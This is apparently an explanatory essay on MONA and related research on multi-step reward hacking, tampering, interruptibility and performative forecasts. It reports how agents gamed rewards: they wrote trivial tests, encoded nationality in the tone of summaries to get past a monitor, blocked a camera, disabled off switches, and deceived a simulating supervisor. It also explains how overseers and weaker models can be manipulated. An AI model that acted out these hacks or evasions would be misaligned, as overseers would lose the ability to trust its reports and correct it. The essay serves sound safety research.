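### Counting the rewards of the next M steps

Refreshing a frozen copy lengthens the agent's horizon indirectly. The M-step variant of MONA does so openly, by choosing the action that maximizes the expected value of

r^I(now) + γ r^I(1 step later) + … + γ^M r^I(M steps later) + r^A(the step after that)

In this mixed continuation, the current agent takes the steps inside the window, and the overseer forecasts whatever follows. In the programming task, if the window covers both steps, the set-up action is worth 4 + 6p however cautious the overseer is, because nothing remains to forecast.

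Farquhar and colleagues explain that the window, unlike ordinary discounting, gives nearby rewards a high weight and is meant to give rewards beyond its edge no influence. They add that those later rewards can still have some influence when the window is longer than one step, because the agent's later actions have their own windows, which reach further ahead, and those actions affect what happens inside the earlier window.

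Suppose, for example, that each window covers two steps and the profit from exploiting loose tests arrives at the third. When the agent decides at the first step whether to loosen the tests, the profit is out of range. At the second step it is in range, so the agent learns to exploit the tests. If exploiting them is also quicker than honest work, and saved time earns some reward at the second step, that reward falls inside the first decision's window. Loosening the tests then looks better than it would if the agent were going to finish honestly. If exploiting is slower, loosening the tests looks worse. Either way, the distant profit affects the first decision only through a side effect of the second. Farquhar and colleagues call the impact of this coupling hard to predict and think it is likely more benign than straightforward optimization. That seems plausible, because the first decision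 gets no direct credit for the distant profit.

An agent with a longer window can also earn less, as in their decision problem with returns of 91 and −91. The agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, and its later actions make no difference. One set of rewards that produces these totals is 1, −10, 100 on the upper path and 0, 9, −100 on the lower. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and goes up. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and goes down, where it loses 100 on the third step.

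Neither agent considers rewards beyond its window. If the overseer added an exact forecast of the remaining reward, the two-step agent would compare −9 + 100 with 9 − 100 and go up. The example is therefore a reason to distrust long windows without good approval at the end, but it doesn't show that a longer window is harmful when the approval is accurate.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

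The policy-iteration proof holds only if training improves the agent in every state, including states it never visits. Most real training improves the agent only in the states it visits, so an agent that always begins with the standard fix gets no practice at finishing a restructured program.

Let q be the chance that the agent finishes the restructuring well. Restructuring is then worth 9q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 7q, which exceeds the 6 for the standard fix only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If q starts at 0, the overseer correctly forecasts 2. The agent then avoids restructuring and never learns to finish it, so the forecast remains correct. If the overseer had kept forecasting 9 instead, the agent would have restructured, failed for a while and perhaps learned to finish well, which would have made the 9 correct.

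A low forecast can keep the agent away from the exploit in the same way, since an agent that never loosens the tests never learns to exploit them. Occasional random exploration can break either pattern, but in this task it is more likely to lead the agent to the exploit than to the redesign. This is because the exploit needs a success rate of only 1/3 to be worth setting up, and fooling a weak test is probably easier to learn than completing a redesign.

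Research on *performative prediction* studies forecasts that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it considers them likely to default, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how some US school districts predict which students may not graduate and then help those students, so a justified warning can turn out false.

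Perdomo and colleagues call a predictive model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The forecast that the agent will fail at restructuring is performatively stable, because nothing in the agent's later behaviour contradicts it.

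Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the stable forecast can differ from the one with the smallest error. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θ and the actual chance is 0.6 + 0.3θ, because the coin partly follows the forecast. (In the full example, a visible feature sets the direction of the bias.) The stable forecast is about 64%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. A forecast of 75% has the smallest average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230 for the stable forecast, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. The 75% forecast is less accurate about the chance of heads, but its average error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

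The difference can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which repeated retraining converges to the worst available model when the strength of influence is moderate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, but that these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. An overseer who checks forecasts against the agent's behaviour may therefore find them accurate and have no reason to suspect that a different forecast would have trained a better agent.

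These results only partly apply to training an agent. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, but raising the forecast for loosening the tests from 5.9 to 6.1 can completely change what the agent does first. The theorem also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. An agent keeps what it has learned, so the same forecasts can have different effects in the first week and the tenth.

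The most encouraging result is in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, so watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction. Hardt proves that if each retraining shrinks the predictions enough, they converge to a multiple of the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model, even if the model's influence is much stronger than that part. An overseer would similarly like to separate an action's own value from the part that depends on the agent's current habits.

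Hardt's proof can still hold if the model makes some kinds of case rare in the data, but not if it eliminates them. An agent that never restructures eliminates the case the overseer needs to see. A developer can add such cases by starting some training episodes in a program that is already half restructured. The agent then practises finishing, q rises, and the overseer has a reason to raise the forecast. Starting episodes with loose tests would teach the exploit just as well, so the developer has to choose what the agent practises.

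Miller and colleagues recommend anticipating how the data will respond to a model instead of retraining until nothing changes. An overseer could similarly score restructuring by what the agent would achieve with some practice, and give it a 9 before the agent has ever succeeded. But if the overseer anticipates measured reward, the overseer would also give loosening the tests a 10 before the agent has learned to exploit anything.

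## Causal analysis: what each assumption rewards the agent for influencing

Causal analysis identifies what an agent could change to raise its score. For example, loosening the tests might score 10 because somebody ran the task to the end and exploited them, or because an overseer expected that to happen. In the first case the agent gains by changing later events, and in the second by changing the overseer's expectations.

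### Diagrams and control incentives

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's decision, facts about the world, and utility, the quantity that training maximizes. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. To test for a control incentive on opinions, imagine that the system shows one set of posts, but the user's opinions change as if it had shown a different set, d. The incentive exists if this would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy:

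E[U with X responding to d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is utility and X is the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. No choice of numbers can create the incentive without such a chain, but when there is one, whether the incentive exists depends on the actual numbers.

One proposed design is meant to remove the path through the user's opinions by rewarding the system for predicted clicks. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which has to predict what the original user would click on. If its predictions reflect how earlier posts changed the user, the system is again rewarded for manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA with no environment reward.

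The criterion covers a single decision. To apply it to an agent that acts many times, an analyst can add a continuation policy to the diagram (a policy for the later decisions).

### Why a predicted score cuts the path

In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, sᵢ is the state that action aᵢ directly affects, and each state leads to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts every later reward as utility, so there is a path to the reward at every later step j:

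aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA only two rewards count for action aᵢ, and the paths to them are short:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^I

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ^A

The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to either reward. By Theorem 3.1 of *MONA*, the agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, its immediate reward and its approval, but not on any later state or reward. The claim about later states and rewards is the stronger one, because the absence of a path rules out an incentive, whereas a path shows only that one is possible.

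In the programming task, suppose the agent loosens the tests and the overseer scores this step before the agent takes the second. The program that the agent finally submits can't affect the first step's score, because the overseer has already given it. This argument fails if somebody finishes the task first and the overseer scores the result, because this adds an arrow from later states to the approval.

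The theorem is about incentives to influence what follows, but an agent can learn a harmful first step without one. For example, an exact forecast of ideal play by measured reward still leads the agent to loosen the tests, even though no path runs through the final program. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition excludes side-effects like this, where every optimal policy affects a variable in some way but the variable never affects utility.

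The definition also leaves out the agent's reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over something, from intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy. The two share graphical criteria, and an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility. By that standard, the agent doesn't intend the later exploit when it loosens the tests, but the overseer still ends up with −5.

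The missing path matters when nobody foresees the hack. If the overseer doesn't think of the exploit, the forecast for loosening the tests stays at 4, whereas running the task to the end could reveal the 10. Forecasting can still reward a bad plan by mistake, but it doesn't involve trying plans out and keeping the ones that score well.

The diagram also has two limitations. First, it treats each step as a single node, so we can't use it to rule out a hack that fits inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage in one step, and they warn that this may be a strong constraint for very capable agents. Second, Everitt and colleagues say that causal diagrams don't handle causal relationships that change over time well. A diagram of a single task doesn't show how last week's exploits can raise this week's forecasts.

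### Influence over the overseer's judgement

The agent can still influence its approval by influencing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it gives the agent another way to persuade. They would allow such explanations, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

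An agent may also be able to tamper with the scores directly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for myopic agents that learn from approval. One solution is to score each action before the agent carries it out, but then the agent has to wait for the overseer at every step.

*Decoupled approval* avoids the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training reinforces only the action the overseer judged.

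Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 6 and a tampering action deserves 2, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the agent asks about the action it takes, honesty scores 6 and tampering scores 12, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the choices are decoupled, so the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes. If it tampers half the time, tampering adds 5 on average to the score of either action. Honesty then averages 11 and tampering averages 7, the same gap of 4 as without any tampering.

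Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for *policy gradient* training, which raises the probability of an action in proportion to its score. Write k for the action in question, π(k | s) for its probability and c for the amount that tampering adds. Because c is independent of k, its average contribution to the update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c] × 0 = 0

In experiments in a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered, while decoupled agents did the task well without tampering. Decoupling works even if the overseer doesn't recognize tampering.

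The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit this assumption. Persuasion is an obvious exception. If the wording of a proposed action flatters the overseer, the flattery raises only that action's score, so decoupling doesn't cancel it out.

Their theory also assumes that an agent which always takes the most approved action maximizes the true return over the whole task. An ideal forecast by the overseer's own valuation satisfies this assumption if it is accurate, but a takeover forecast usually doesn't. Decoupling still protects takeover scores from tampering, but it can't stop them from undervaluing groundwork.

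### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies them to loosening the tests, assuming every score is in measured reward. As before, p is the chance that the agent exploits loose tests. n is the chance that the overseer exploits them while finishing the task, perhaps without realizing it.

| How the overseer gets the score | What the score depends on | Score for loosening the tests |
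|---|---|---|
| Predicts the result if the overseer finishes | The overseer's own plan for finishing | 4 |
| Predicts the result if the agent finishes, without observing it | What the overseer expects of the agent | 4 + 6 × the overseer's estimate of p |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | What the predictor expects | 4 + 6 × the predictor's estimate of p |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | What the overseer actually does | 4 + 6n |
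| Has the agent finish in a simulator | What the agent does in the simulator | 4 + 6p |
| Observes the agent's real outcome | What the agent does in the real environment | 4 + 6p |

As before, the agent learns to loosen the tests once the relevant chance exceeds 1/3.

When the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, the action affects the score through the overseer's plan. Training rewards the agent for leaving the work in a state that the overseer believes they could use. This is the most restrictive of the six options.

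Farquhar and colleagues often prefer a prediction that assumes the agent will continue the task. People can usually evaluate a plan more easily than they can devise it and carry it out, so this assumption allows plans that the overseer couldn't complete. The agent's actions can then affect its reward through the overseer's opinion of the agent. Training rewards actions whose usefulness the overseer can see, but it also rewards seeming competent, because an overseer who thinks highly of the agent will give higher scores to ambitious first steps.

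If the overseer consults a prediction market or a research team, the action affects the score through the predictor's beliefs and report. Training then rewards whatever the predictor expects to succeed. Traders who foresee the hidden nationality in the loan summaries let that hack affect the score by including it in their price without mentioning it. In the programming task, traders who know that the agent always exploits loose tests would price the first step at 10. No later event affects that price, so Theorem 3.1 still holds, but it doesn't keep the traders' knowledge of the hack out of the score.

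Using the market to forecast the overseer's own valuation helps only if the overseer can recognize the damage by the time the bets are settled.

When the overseer actually finishes the task, real later events affect the score again:

action → later state → what the overseer does → result → score

This may give the agent an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say that it prevents hacks the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but not hacks the overseer might complete without realizing it. For example, the agent could loosen the tests and leave a note advising whoever finishes the program to rely on them. If the note raises n to 0.4, loosening the tests scores 6.4, more than the standard fix. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows this kind of failure with a frozen model in the overseer's place.

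An overseer who only *predicts* how they would finish is much harder to exploit this way, because people don't usually expect to be fooled. The continuation policy is the same human in both cases, but observing the result lets the agent gain reward from that human's mistakes.

When the agent finishes the task in a simulator, the causal path from an action to its reward runs through the agent's own later actions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining protection is that training can't reward a hack that relies on something missing from the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues say that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. If the overseer instead scores real outcomes from the whole task, the method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit.

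The order is only rough, and the programming task can reverse part of it. Traders who know that p is 1 give loosening the tests a 10, while a careful overseer with n at 0.05 gives it 4.3 after finishing the work. The market ranks as the safer of the two, but here only the market rewards the hack. Which is safer depends on how much the traders know about the agent's habits and how easily the agent can mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues leave comparing the six options in a realistic setting to future work.

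### Handing every next step to a weaker model

Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of *MONA*, proposed a related scheme, *incremental steering*, in *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. It is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

In incremental steering, a strong model writes one step of reasoning, and a trusted weaker model completes the rest. The result becomes the score for the strong model's step. This is a frozen continuation with a roll-out. The strong model gains only from steps that the weaker model can use, so it gains nothing from using a code that only the strong model understands.

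Unlike MONA, the scheme uses real results to determine the score, so an overseer's poor forecast can't mislead the strong model. But it needs more training data, and each step affects its score through everything the weaker model does next. Farquhar and colleagues say that frozen roll-outs in general remove the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but not with the frozen model. Biddulph has acknowledged that a strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack.

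The danger may grow after training, when the strong model takes all the steps itself. Suppose it can word its first step so that the weaker model exploits the loose tests 40% of the time. Loosening the tests then scores 6.4, and the strong model learns to do it. When the strong model continues alone, it may follow its own suggestion every time, for a result worth −5 to the overseer. The weaker model therefore has to refuse bad suggestions often enough that the strong model gains nothing by steering it. In this task, the weaker model can give in up to one time in three before loosening the tests becomes worthwhile. If the exploit scored 100 instead of 10, the limit would be one time in 48.

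### When a human can override the agent

A human may also interrupt the agent partway through a task, whatever the forecast assumed. Two standard learning algorithms treat these interruptions differently because they assume different continuations. Both keep a table of action values, and after each step they move one entry towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken

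Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the best available action, as judged by measured reward. Sarsa uses whatever action actually comes next, even one that a human forces on the agent.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important and earns more reward, but it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

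Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, and they call an agent *safely interruptible* if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or alternate between two states and earn 1 per step. In the second state, a human sometimes forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, and with γ at 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and alternating 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time, alternating is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state where the human intervenes.

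*Safe Sarsa* fixes this with a small change. When a human overrides the agent, the algorithm ignores the forced action and computes its target from an action drawn from the agent's own policy. In effect, it assumes that the current agent will choose all later actions without interruption. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability that it obeys an interruption has to start below 1 and approach 1 gradually.

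*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong by comparing two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was executed, while "virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, much as Safe Sarsa does. Only the empirical version learns to avoid overrides.

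They also test evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward and make no assumption about the next action. In one test, the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality, while honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

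In another test, the agent can disable its off switch. In a third, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

| Algorithm | Behaviour under simulated oversight | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit, gets caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to exploit, gets caught | No | Yes |
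| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits there, would behave honestly if simulated | Yes | No |

In the oversight test, each algorithm reached the same strategy in all 100 training runs. In the off-switch test, individual virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies, so that result is less settled. Evolution strategies received the most reward in the oversight test by learning to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

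No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and whisky cases. A human override and drunkenness both replace the agent's chosen actions, and each algorithm either accounts for such replacements or ignores them. Ignoring them usually reduces the agent's reward, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) also notes. Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm could handle both cases correctly only if a designer can choose which interventions it treats as overrides and which as ordinary events in the environment.

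### When a forecast should count the chance of takeover

These results concern algorithms that learn from experience, so applying them to an overseer's forecasts is an inference. But an overseer has more freedom than the algorithms, because the overseer can treat different interventions differently in a forecast.

Suppose the agent in the programming task can finish a restructured program well, but there is a 60% chance that a human takes over after the first step. Restructuring is worth 9 if the agent finishes and 3 if the human does, for an average of 5.4. The agent could instead restructure the program and also disable the alert that would bring the human in. Disabling the alert lowers the value by 1 point but guarantees that the agent finishes, so this action is worth 8. The overseer can forecast in three ways.

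| First action | Ignore takeover | Count it, and let the action change its chance | Count it at 60% for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fix | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Restructure | 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Restructure and disable the alert | 8 | 8 | 4.4 |
| What the agent learns to do | Restructure | Disable the alert | Standard fix |

An overseer who ignores the possibility of human takeover gives the agent no reason to resist it, as with Q-learning. But the agent also has no reason to prepare for it, so the human is often left with a half-restructured program. An overseer who accounts for takeover realistically teaches the agent to disable the alert, much as empirical Sarsa learns to disable the off switch.

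If the overseer assumes the same 60% chance of human takeover after every action, the agent chooses work that a human can finish and gains nothing by keeping the human out. The assumption removes the causal path in which an action affects the score by changing the chance of takeover, much as using predicted clicks removes the path through the user's opinions. The same assumption may also suit scheduled interruptions, which Orseau and Armstrong leave as an open problem. If an agent expects to be stopped at 2 a.m., they want it to prepare for the interruption without resisting it, and they suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

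A roll-out can do the same only if something other than the agent's behaviour, such as a coin toss, determines whether the human intervenes. Otherwise the agent can raise its score by avoiding whatever prompts the human to intervene.

The overseer wants human intervention to remain possible, so the forecast should hold the chance of intervention constant. But if the agent might damage its own tools or drink the whisky, the forecast should reflect how the action changes that risk, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

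Holding the chance of takeover constant also removes a deterrent. If the human usually steps in because the agent is behaving badly, the prospect of interruption no longer lowers the score for bad behaviour. The overseer then has to recognize that behaviour and mark it down directly.

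## Experiments with myopically trained agents

Most of the experimental evidence on myopic training with far-sighted approval comes from three small tasks in *MONA*. In each task, Farquhar and colleagues trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA. Both methods used the same step-by-step scores and differed only in how they assigned credit across steps. In two of the tasks, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, and takes only two steps. The third task is a grid world, which allows longer plans.

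### Writing tests, then code

One task closely resembles the programming example used so far. The agent reads a short Python problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code that should pass them. A fixed language model rates whether each test is valid and correct. The code's score is the share of the agent's own tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The rating instructions don't cover whether the tests would catch bad code, so trivial tests can score well.

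After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent exploits this. Asked to sort a list, it writes the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and submits code that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent calls Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents get more measured reward, but the MONA agents do better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

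Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent doesn't write trivial tests too, since a rater that checks only correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replied that nothing in MONA's training would push the agent towards trivial tests, so the tests it writes would depend on its initial habits. Filan wasn't convinced, because trivial tests are also the shortest to write. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the rater scores more comprehensive tests slightly higher, despite its instructions. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

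Some of MONA's success here may therefore come from the rater partly detecting the problem. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test odd. But the result is weaker evidence of how MONA would perform with an overseer who sees nothing wrong with the tests.

The MONA agent can still cheat within a single step by writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty was meant to prevent it. Gemini also already solved such problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues artificially weakened it at the start by telling it to act as a bad programmer, so that training could improve it. They believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

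### Deciding loans from a summary

The earlier example about hidden nationality comes from the loan task. The agent summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it while seeing only the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that an agent gets less reward if it ignores nationality. They labeled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these labels. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it perfectly.

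A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash monitors the summary and gives a penalty of up to 1 for discussing or hinting at nationality. The decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that matches the label with probability x therefore earns, on average,

x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1

Deciding by cash flow alone earns 0.4, the best possible score without nationality. Deciding by nationality earns 1.

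Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor detected no mention of nationality by either group, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002. To test whether nationality was affecting the decisions anyway, the team changed each applicant's nationality and kept everything else the same, including the correct label. This change would lower an agent's score from 1 to −1 if it relied entirely on nationality, and would have no effect if it ignored nationality. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

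The ordinary agents were hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the teacher was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. The agent sometimes made a fairly good application look worse by pointing out missing information, such as the applicant's credit history.

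In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which meant the agent was rewarded for discussing nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone instead. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

This reluctance also affects what the MONA result shows. Under MONA, the monitor's score is the only reward for the summary, and it was almost always close to zero, so the agent had very little to learn at that step. Its summaries probably stayed neutral because nothing pushed them away from neutrality, rather than because the approval taught it to write useful ones. Filan asked how the agent could decide well from summaries that training never rewarded for being useful. Lindner replied that each application contains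 only about five to ten relevant facts and that the summary has no length limit. The agent can easily repeat everything. A task in which good preparation is difficult would be a better test of approval.

Filan also wondered whether the agent might pick up accidental traces of nationality. For example, summaries of Welsh applicants' cases might always read slightly differently, and myopic training would reward the decision step for noticing. Lindner suspected that the training was too weak, or the model too poor at decoding, for this to happen, but said that harder optimization might still produce it. He expected such accidents to be less likely when the agent must pass on more than one bit of information.

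### When a frozen model makes the decision

Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring the summary by its results. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. This setup uses a frozen continuation with a roll-out, and the training was still myopic.

The decisions again depended on nationality. The agent learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, and the frozen model rejected them more often, even though it had no information about the hack. The causal path through the frozen model was enough for the hack to return.

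Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for keeping real consequences out of the approval. The experiment does show that freezing the finisher isn't enough to make it safe. But the two kinds of approval differ in more than one way. The language-model rating is based only on signs of nationality, without assuming a particular finisher or observing a decision. The roll-out uses a specific finisher and bases the reward on whether its decision matches a biased label.

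This comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. An overseer who had to *predict* whether the frozen model would match the label might not have noticed that tone affected the decision, and would then have had no reason to reward it. If the team had kept the roll-out but subtracted points whenever swapping the nationality changed the frozen model's decision, the same finisher and observed outcomes would have discouraged the hack. The experiment is therefore evidence only against the combination of a frozen finisher, an observed result and a faulty measured reward.

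### How much the two steps depend on each other

Since tone alone can sway a frozen model, the ordinary agents' original hack might have needed only one step. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the agent's own. They call the result the *learned decision advantage*:

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

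If the frozen model does just as well from the same summaries, the advantage is zero. The higher the advantage, the more success depends on the agent making the decision itself.

For MONA, the advantage is about 50%. If the agent earns 0.4, the frozen model earns 0.2 from the same summaries, which corresponds to matching the label 60% of the time. For ordinary training, the advantage starts low and gradually rises to a similar level.

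Farquhar and colleagues interpret the rise as a change of strategy. Early in training, the ordinary agent writes slanted summaries that would sway almost any reader, so the frozen model does nearly as well as the agent. Later, the agent learns to write summaries that it can decode better than the frozen model can, even though this makes them less useful to the frozen model. The later strategy needs both steps to work together, so it counts as multi-step reward hacking.

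A high advantage doesn't by itself show hacking, because it can come from skill at making decisions as well as from skill at reading a code. The MONA agent has an advantage of 50% even though it writes neutral summaries. It has learned to weigh cash flow correctly, while the frozen model has had no training on these decisions. An ordinary agent would also have an advantage of 50% if it earned 0.8 from a private code and the frozen model earned 0.4.

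A low figure isn't reassuring either, because the early slanted summaries are already a hack, and a frozen roll-out rewards that kind of hack. The rise under ordinary training could also be partly due to better honest decisions. A cleaner test would swap the applicant's nationality and compare how often the agent and the frozen model change their decisions. If the agent changed its decision far more often, it would be picking up information about nationality that the frozen model missed.

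### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox takes place on a small grid, usually 4×4, with two boxes and a hole. The agent has up to 50 moves. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want it to push in one box, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues defined a true reward that gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each box after that. They computed the best policy under this reward and used its value function as the approval. The approval therefore assumes that every later action will be the best one under the designers' own reward.

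The optimality theorem for ideal forecasts doesn't quite apply, because the immediate reward still comes from the faulty environment, which gives a point for the extra box. An agent next to that box with the camera already blocked would therefore probably still push it in. MONA protects against this because neither the immediate reward nor the approval favours blocking the camera in the first place.

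To imitate a less reliable overseer, the team added normally distributed errors with standard deviation ε to the approval. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps the agent optimizes together, from one step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary reinforcement learning). The table shows the results.

| Approval | One-step horizon | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The agent pushes in one box, as intended | The agent increasingly learns to block the camera |
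| Noisy | The agent fails more often as the noise grows | The agent does the task more reliably, but hacks if the horizon is too long |
| None | The agent fails to learn the task | The agent learns the task, and avoids hacking better than with very noisy approval |

Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking. That is encouraging because the noise was severe for this task. The penalty for a wasted move is only 0.01, while the noise in the approval reached a standard deviation of 0.9 in one comparison. Errors that large hide the difference between most moves, but a longer horizon helps because it includes the real point for the box. Very noisy approval is probably worse than none because it makes some states with a blocked camera look valuable by chance.

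A real overseer's mistakes would be more systematic than the random noise in these experiments. For example, an overseer might undervalue plans they couldn't finish themselves, or overvalue plans the agent can't finish. We therefore can't tell from these results how much harm a wrong assumption about who will finish the plan would do.

The safe horizon depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent had to use one, two or three of them to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Farquhar and colleagues note that in practice a developer wouldn't know how complex the hack was and would have to estimate it conservatively.

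Another experiment tested whether MONA merely keeps agents from discovering the hack. The researchers took a neural-network agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA and exact approval. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. The published graph shows the best of three runs, but the researchers describe the other two as similar. This is better evidence about incentives than the other results, because the agent already knew the hack and training still removed it.

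### Learned approval on a small budget

Exact approval requires a computer to solve the task under the true reward, which nobody can do when that reward is hard to write down. In a March 2026 preprint, Heath replaced exact approval with learned approval. The preprint has not gone through peer review, unlike *MONA*, which Farquhar and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

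Heath worked from the neural-network results that the original team had released. With ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and exact approval, it hacked 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed that the original data contain these figures but did not independently repeat the neural-network training. Heath did re-run the simpler version, which has no neural network.

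The learned approval uses two classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, which Heath fitted to examples from recorded episodes. Heath tried several ways of building approval, with training budgets of 768, 1,536 and 3,072 steps. In the best run with learned approval, the rate of intended behaviour was 11.9% and the agent never hacked.

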